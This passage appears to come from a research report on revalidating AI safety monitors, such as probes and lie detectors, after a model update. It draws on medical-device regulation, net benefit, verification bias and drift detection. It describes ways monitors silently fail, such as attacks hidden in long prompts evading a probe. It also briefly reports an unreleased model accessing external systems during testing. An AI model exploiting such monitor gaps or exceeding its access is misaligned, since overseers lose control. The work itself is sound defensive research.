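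*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates a company that repeatedly submits new versions of a medical algorithm, some of them worse than the current one. One simple policy compared each version with the latest approved version, and another compared it with the first. Policies that did not control errors across the whole series of tests regularly led to biocreep, a gradual decline in performance over successive approvals. Policies that controlled these errors limited the decline and still approved most of the useful changes that a test could detect. The simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same, so they don't show how well the policies would work for a monitor when users' requests to the monitored model change too.

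Repeated testing also gives a bad monitor more chances to pass by luck. With a 95% interval, a monitor whose true loss is exactly at the margin passes about once in 40 tests. If a lab tests 12 such monitors in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 26%.

Feng and colleagues require a new version to be better on at least one measure and not much worse on any other. This suits a company that chooses when to change its product, but it is too strict for a monitor that must be revalidated because the language model has changed. A more practical rule, again a proposal, is to compare each new monitor with both the latest approved version and a reference version, initially the first one approved. The lab would replace the reference only when a later monitor is clearly better. Feng and colleagues also tested each version only on newly collected data, so that developers couldn't adapt to a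 test set they had already seen.

### Weighing missed cases against false alarms

Separate limits for recall and false positives don't settle whether a change that improves one and worsens the other is acceptable. Medical statisticians use net benefit for this. Sadatsafavi and colleagues define it, in effect, as

net benefit = (true positives/n) − (false positives/n) × w,

where n is the number of all cases and w is the cost of a false alarm relative to that of a missed case. In medicine, w comes from the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who treats patients at a 2% risk accepts 49 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so w is 1/49. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of 0, and a useful monitor must beat both that and flagging everything.

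Shire and Kim's largest shift, the update of Mistral-7B from base to chat, shows how much depends on w. The table assumes that 1% of prompts are harmful, and it includes the result of resetting the threshold.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | Net benefit if a miss costs as much as 50 false alarms | Net benefit if a miss costs as much as 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 39.6% | 1.01% | 0.0038 | 0.0030 |
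| After, old threshold | 79.1% | 15.12% | 0.0049 | −0.0071 |
| After, new threshold | 35.1% | About 1% | 0.0033 | 0.0025 |

Of 10,000 prompts, 100 are harmful. Before the model is updated, the monitor catches about 40 of them and raises 100 false alarms. After the update, the frozen monitor catches 79 and raises about 1,500. If one miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the 39 extra detections outweigh the 1,400 extra false alarms. The monitor does equally well before and after the update if a miss is as bad as about 35 false alarms. Below about 19, the frozen monitor is worse than having no monitor.

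If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, resetting the threshold lowers net benefit from 0.0049 to 0.0033. The original 1% target was too strict for that ratio, and the update happened to correct it. Riley and colleagues also note that a miscalibrated clinical model may still be useful. A lab should therefore reconsider its target during revalidation, not just restore the old one.

The assumed share of harmful prompts matters as much as the weights given to misses and false alarms. If only 100 conversations in a million are harmful, even the pre-update monitor is worse than no monitor unless a miss is more than about 255 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable if a flag only sends the conversation to a second classifier, but probably not if it blocks the user. The calculation also treats every false alarm as equally bad, although a large number of them may cause reviewers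 to overlook real cases.

Common summary measures don't account for the relative harm of missed cases and false flags. In this example, the share of flags that are right falls from 28% to 5% and F1 falls from 0.33 to 0.09, regardless of how harmful a missed case is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) criticises F1 for ignoring true negatives and being hard to interpret. It also describes the share of flags that are right as more relevant to a decision than recall, because whoever receives a flag doesn't yet know whether the case is positive. A lab should report that share alongside recall and the false-positive rate. If colleagues disagree about the relative harm of missed cases and false flags, the lab can report net benefit for several values of w.

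### One threshold, two definitions

All these calculations assume that "a 1% false-positive rate" has one agreed definition, but Cooney and colleagues found a paper whose text and code defined it differently. They had compared several probes, including the Apollo probe from a 2025 paper by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. According to that paper's text, the researchers averaged the token scores in each response and set the threshold so that 1% of benign responses exceeded it. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the benign responses and set the threshold at their 99th percentile.

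When Cooney and colleagues followed the text, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%, even though the probe had not changed. The original researchers had already warned that small choices could change recall considerably, though Cooney and colleagues write that one might not have expected this choice to matter much.

The two rules can give different thresholds when responses vary in length. Suppose 95 benign responses have 200 tokens each, only 1% of those tokens score above 1, and every response's average is below 1. Another five benign responses have four tokens each, all scoring 3. The short responses contribute only 20 of the 19,020 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the pool stays close to 1. But each short response averages 3, so a threshold of 1 flags all five, a false-positive rate of 5%. If all the responses were equally long, the threshold would probably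 be too high and flag fewer than 1% of benign responses, because averages vary less than single tokens. In the Apollo case, correcting the threshold lowered recall, so the original threshold was too low and flagged more than 1% of the benign responses.

A gap of this size can decide whether a safety claim holds. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that an answer is a lie, and the detector doesn't flag it. With 96% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the chance falls to 1%. With 73.2% recall it falls only to 6.3%, which would not support a claim that the chance is below 5%.

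The same confusion could arise during revalidation. If one engineer set the old threshold by response and another resets it by token, the alarm rate will change even if the language model hasn't. Details such as the handling of ties can also differ. Shire and Kim flag a score equal to the threshold, while Whittle and colleagues flag only higher scores. A simple safeguard is to store a few dozen texts with their expected activations, scores and verdicts, and to check that any new version of the monitoring code reproduces those values.

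### A minimum validation record

TRIPOD is an established reporting guideline in medicine, and its 2024 update, TRIPOD+AI, covers machine learning as well as regression. Riley and colleagues note that researchers following TRIPOD should explain how they arrived at their sample size. For a test of AUROC and calibration, that means stating the expected performance, the expected share of positive cases and the target interval widths.

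Regulators have also dealt with products that change often. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a manufacturer describe planned changes to an AI device, how it will validate them, and their possible effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. An FDA slide presentation adds that the plan should include predefined acceptance criteria for each change.

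A lab could keep a similar record for every update to a monitored model. The entries below are a proposal.

| Entry | What the lab writes down |
|---|---|
| Model version | A digital fingerprint of the exact weights, plus the configuration, number format, tokenizer and chat format |
| Scoring rule | The layer, the tokens, how the monitor combines them, the stored means and standard deviations, the weights and the code |
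| Threshold | Its value, the texts used to set it, and whether the target rate applies to tokens, responses or conversations |
| Acceptance rule | The margins, the reasons for them and the reference version, all dated before the test |
| Test sets | The stored and new cases, the reason for their number, how people checked the labels, and any overlap with training data |
| Results | Recall and false-positive rate at the live threshold, overall and by category, with intervals, plus AUROC |
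| Failures | Every test the monitor failed and every repair that did not work |

Shire and Kim's study already meets several of these standards. They identified each model by its exact revision. They also kept a dated registry of 137 entries, 107 of them predictions, and reported every prediction, including those that failed. When they searched for overlaps between their data sets, they found eight pairs of prompts that differed only in capital letters or spacing. The registry was in their own repository, which gives outsiders less assurance than a public registry would. A lab's private record has the same weakness unless an outside reviewer can inspect it.

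The cases a lab needs depend on the type of update and on whether the monitor reads users' requests or the model's own answers. These numbers are also proposals and assume a monitor with a 1% false-positive target.

| Update | Stored cases, run through both models | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Number format or quantization | 5,000 benign and 400 harmful | None |
| Adapter or further post-training | The same, plus borderline benign prompts | If the monitor reads answers: 5,000 benign answers and 100 harmful ones per category |
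| New release, size or architecture | The same, plus borderline benign prompts | As above, with at least 400 harmful answers in total |

If the lab draws the 5,000 new benign answers from ordinary use, where nearly all answers are benign, people need to check only the 50 or so that the monitor flags. The harmful answers take more effort. With 100 per category, a recall of 80% has a margin of error of 8 points, so the test can reveal a large failure in one category but not a small one. Shire and Kim's successful check for targeted attacks used only 47 to 99 labelled prompts per category.

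A lab may be unable to collect this many spontaneous lies. With only 30, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of 14 points, so the true recall could easily be below 70%. The lab could still use the monitor as one safeguard among several, but it should not treat the absence of an alert as evidence that the model is honest.

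## When should a check be triggered, and what should be watched between updates?

A full test of a monitor that reads a model's answers takes thousands of fresh answers, at least 400 of them harmful and labelled. A lab that runs a dozen monitors and changes its model every few weeks probably can't fully test every monitor after each change. It can run the checks that take less work on all of them at every change and keep the labelled tests for the monitors most likely to have failed. Monitors also need watching between updates, because users change what they ask even when the model stays the same.

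### Predicting which monitors will fail

Duan trained a predictor to estimate how much AUROC a frozen probe will lose, before anyone runs the probe on the updated model. It has four groups of inputs:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Description | The model, monitor, layer and kind of update |
| Performance on the old model | AUROC, calibration error, recall at a low false-positive rate |
| Signs of fragility | How far AUROC exceeds the 0.75 entry requirement, and how the purpose of the update relates to what the monitor detects |
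| Geometry | The distance between the average positive and negative activations, the spread within each class, and the size of the probe's weights |

A crude forecast does fairly well here because fine-tuning does far more damage than quantization. Duan therefore compared the predictor with eight lookup tables, which forecast a probe's loss from the average loss in similar past cases, such as those with the same update, layer and monitor. To simulate an unfamiliar update, Duan left one update out of the training data and then ranked its cases by predicted loss. Duan did the same with monitors, models and whole families of updates. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, where 1 means the order was right and 0 means no relation.

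| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 12 updates | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One of 6 update families | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
| One of 4 monitors | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One of 2 models | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

Duan decided in advance that a gain of 0.05 in two of the four tests would count as success. The predictor achieved that gain in three tests but fell short in the fourth, which tested it on a model it had not seen. Because the study had only two models, the predictor had to learn from one and forecast the other. A lab faces much the same problem when it releases a new model.

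The gain of 0.136 on unseen families may be an overestimate. LoRA and merged LoRA damaged almost exactly the same probes, so when Duan left one out, the predictor could still learn from the other.

The predictor is useful for deciding what to test first, but Duan says it must not replace measurement. When only 30% of the cases could be tested, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the big AUROC drops than the alternatives. But its forecasts were off by 0.024 on average, about half the size of a big drop, so a probe with a predicted loss of 0.03 could easily lose 0.05. It also forecasts only AUROC, which barely changed for the monitors whose thresholds failed in Shire and Kim's study. Even a perfect forecast would have ranked those monitors near the bottom for testing.

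We suggest running the estimated-rate check on every monitor and using the predicted order only for the labelled tests. The lab should also give a few of those tests to randomly chosen monitors, because otherwise it won't learn which failures the predictor misses. A lab with no record of past failures can start from a simple ranking, because the description of the model, monitor, layer and update alone gave a correlation of 0.669, and adding all the other inputs raised it only to 0.703.

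### Changes that should trigger a check

Duan recommends revalidating monitors after any fine-tuning, including with small adapters, and making low-effort spot checks after quantization. The table is a proposal that extends this advice to other changes.

| Change | Check before it goes live |
|---|---|
| Hardware, batch size or number format | Replay stored texts and compare scores. If the monitor reads answers, compare individual verdicts too. |
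| Quantization | The same, plus the estimated-rate check and stored harmful prompts |
| Adapter or further training | The estimated-rate check on every monitor, then full tests in order of predicted risk |
| New release, size or architecture | A full test of every monitor, with fresh answers |
| System prompt, chat template or tools | Replay stored texts inside the new prompt or template, with the estimated-rate check and stored harmful prompts |
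| Longer inputs, new languages or new kinds of user | Labelled cases of the new kind |
| The monitor's own code or threshold | Reproduce the stored scores and verdicts |

The system prompt is the easiest of these to overlook because editing it doesn't change the model's weights. But each token's activation depends on the tokens before it, so an instruction before the user's message alters the activations throughout that message. In Jayabahu's game, probes fitted to the same model under different system prompts ranged from nearly perfect to almost completely backwards on lies. A product team may edit a system prompt several times a month without telling whoever owns the monitor. Business customers often write their own system prompts, and the lab can't test them all, so it should replay its stored texts under a varied sample of those prompts.

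Longer inputs can reduce a monitor's accuracy just as much. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt. It missed 14% of short cyberattack requests but 99% of those placed in very long prompts full of code. It raised false alarms on only 0.5% of harmless long prompts, so an operator watching the number of alarms would not have noticed the missed attacks.

Because small losses can add up, a lab should also test every monitor against the reference version at a fixed interval, perhaps each quarter.

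### Watching for drift

Hospitals also have to choose between updating clinical models on a fixed schedule and updating them when something goes wrong. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) reports that scheduled updating is inefficient and sometimes harmful. Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues there built a system that compares predictions with outcomes as the outcomes come in. It keeps a calibration curve, which relates predicted to observed risk, and adjusts the curve slightly with each new patient.

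The system also tracks recent prediction errors over a window whose length adapts to the data. If errors grow by more than chance would explain, it alerts the hospital and identifies recent patients whose data may be suitable for updating the model. In simulations, most of these patients came from after the drift had begun.

A monitor's operator can copy only part of this, because a hospital eventually learns which patients died, but nobody tells the operator which unflagged conversations were harmful. Without those labels, the operator can still track the monitor's scores.

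Live scores alone don't show why they changed, so a lab can also send a fixed set of stored texts through the live service every day. If the scores on those texts move, someone has changed the model or the way it runs, perhaps without announcing it. If only the live scores move, the traffic has changed. For a monitor that reads answers, the lab should replay stored answers word for word, because newly generated ones would vary.

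The number of alarms is useful for detecting a monitor that fails closed, but not for detecting one that misses more harm. Suppose 100 of a million daily conversations are harmful, and the monitor flags 75% of those and 1% of the rest, or about 10,075 conversations a day. If scores on harmful conversations fall so that the monitor catches only 30% of them, the total drops to about 10,030. Chance alone moves the daily total up or down by as much as about 200, so this drop would go unnoticed. Including labelled harmful prompts in the daily replay would reveal the loss if the stored prompts resemble the attacks users now attempt.

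### Cases that nobody reviews

Reviewers can find new kinds of missed cases only by checking some conversations that the monitor did not flag. Medical researchers face the same problem when only patients who test positive get a definitive examination. They call the resulting error partial verification bias, and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that it makes a test's recall look too high.

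Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan appears to have caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But the 40 biopsied people with normal scans represent 400 people, so their 5 cancers represent 50. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

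The correction is fragile because it depends on so few cases. If those 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one cancer it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced it to 70%. They also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the definitive test. Its corrected AUROC was about as imprecise as the AUROC from a study of 100 people who all had the definitive test.

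Missed cases are rare among the conversations a monitor doesn't flag, so a random sample can easily contain none. Suppose a million conversations go unflagged and 0.05% of them, or 500, are missed cases. A random sample of 2,000 unflagged conversations will contain one missed case on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. Finding none would rule out only a miss rate above about 0.15%, so there could still be as many as 1,500 missed cases.

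The lab can find more by concentrating on conversations that scored just below the threshold. In this invented example, the reviewers still read 2,000:

| Score | Conversations | Missed cases | Reviewed | Expected finds | Each find stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 30 | 10 cases |
| Middling | 90,000 | 150 | 600 | 1 | 150 cases |
| Low | 900,000 | 50 | 400 | 0.02 | 2,250 cases |

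They now find about 31 missed cases instead of one. Dividing 31 by 2,000 would give a miss rate of 1.6%, about thirty times too high, so the lab has to weight each missed case by the number of conversations it represents. The 30 cases in the top group represent 10 conversations each, and the one in the middle group represents 150, so the estimate is 30 × 10 + 1 × 150 = 450 missed cases, close to the true 500.

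The estimated total is still rough, mostly because one chance find in the lowest group would add 2,250 to it. Its standard error is about 370, compared with 500 for the random sample. The main benefits are a fairly precise count just below the threshold, which the lab can follow from month to month, and about 30 real failures to learn from.

Sampling by score works badly if an update gives harmful conversations very low scores. A second detector helps. In *Effectiveness of VIA, Pap, and HPV DNA Testing*, a study of cervical screening in India, researchers sorted women into eight groups by their results on three tests. Within each group, they weighted the women who had biopsy results to represent those who didn't. A lab could likewise group conversations by the verdicts of the probe and a text-only filter, then review many of those that the filter flags but the probe scores low.

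These corrections assume that reviewers choose conversations at random within each group. If staff also read conversations because of complaints, the lab should keep those cases for retraining but leave them out of the estimate.

### What American regulators require of a change plan

The FDA issued its current guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in August 2025. A plan has the same three parts as in the December 2024 version, in which the FDA set out the details:

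- **The changes.** The manufacturer lists a small number of specific changes that it can test. It states how often it expects to make them, whether the software makes them automatically, and whether they will differ between hospitals.
- **The protocol.** For each change, the manufacturer explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. It sets the pass criteria in advance.
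- **The impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all of them together.

Several of the testing rules would suit monitors. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, which guards against a gradual decline. It keeps the test data away from the developers, and it must explain how it will prevent them from learning too much about the data before reusing it. It must also state that if a change fails its test and the failure can't be resolved, it will record the failure and not make the change.

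A plan may cover retraining on new data or accepting images from a new make of scanner. The new scanner is the closest parallel to a model update. No plan can cover a new intended use. A change also falls outside the plan if the plan doesn't list it or the manufacturer makes it by a different method, and it will then probably need a new application to the FDA. Changing the plan itself usually needs one too. By analogy, a lab could use a standing plan to move its cyberattack probe to the next model, but not to turn the probe into a bioweapons monitor.

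If a planned change to a medical device fails its test, the manufacturer can keep selling the old version. A lab can't fall back on its old monitor in the same way, because that monitor may not work on the new model. The lab's plan therefore has to specify in advance whether a failed test delays the model's release or another safeguard takes over.

Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. Of those 43, 72% reported all four elements that the researchers looked for, including a plan for notifying users. The researchers couldn't say why other manufacturers hadn't used the plans. The low uptake suggests that labs may not adopt something similar voluntarily.

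### What AI developers have committed to

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards the model needs. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also planned to publish, with each new model launch, an assessment of how well its safeguards work.

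A rule that requires checks at launch should lead to a fresh assessment of a new model, but it could miss a smaller revision, such as the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may yet address this, since according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company was preparing another version of the framework in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing.

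OpenAI monitors all agentic uses of its Astra model, including during training and evaluation, by reading the model's chain of thought. Such a monitor reads text, so a change of internal coordinates can't break it. But an update can change how openly a model writes out its reasoning, so this kind of monitor needs retesting too.

Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its voluntary safety policy in February 2026 and said it included new measures to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for Risk Reports and for outsiders to review them. Those reports would be a natural place to publish the results of rechecking a monitor. The company has probably already refit at least one probe for a new model, and its shadow deployment was good practice by medical standards.

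Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a rule for setting the threshold, which was to minimise a weighted sum of errors on validation prompts. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted 10 times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question. A team could apply the same rule to each new model. However, their main experiments varied only the prompts, not the monitored model, so they don't show how much an update would change the best threshold.

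Developers could make their activation monitors much easier to judge by stating in each system card whether they had refit each monitor, and giving its recall and false-positive rate on the same stored prompts before and after the update. They could leave out the prompts themselves to avoid helping attackers.

### A check by someone else

A lab that tests its own monitor at every update is doing the recurring local validation that Youssef and colleagues recommend for hospitals. An outsider is more likely to find a different kind of error, such as Epic's flawed definition of sepsis or the mismatch between a lie detector's published threshold rule and its code. Repeating the developers' own tests might never have revealed either fault. The people who build a monitor may also be under pressure to pass it, since a failure could delay the new model.

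The easiest way to make testing independent is to have a second team inside the lab keep its own test cases and never show them to the monitor's developers. This removes some of the pressure and stops the developers from fitting the monitor to the test, but both teams may still share assumptions about what counts as a lie or an attack.

An outside organisation can bring its own definitions and labels. It can send prompts to the lab and receive only scores and verdicts in return, so it doesn't need the model's weights. But the lab will have seen those prompts, so the organisation needs new ones each time.

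Most of the cost of a check is labour. Suppose a test involves 400 harmful answers and 50 flagged benign ones, and two people each spend ten minutes on every answer. That takes 150 hours for one monitor, not counting the time needed to write prompts and settle disagreements. The delay may matter more to a lab than the money, since only ten weeks separated Claude Fable 5.1 from 5.2.

A workable compromise would be for outside testers to check the monitors at every new release and at least once a year, while the internal team covers adapters and smaller revisions. Part of this arrangement already exists in some cases. OpenAI, for example, has said that government agencies and selected safety organisations will test Astra's capabilities. The same testers could examine its monitors during the same visit, but they would need different prompts, because a capability test doesn't show whether a monitor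 would catch the model using that capability.
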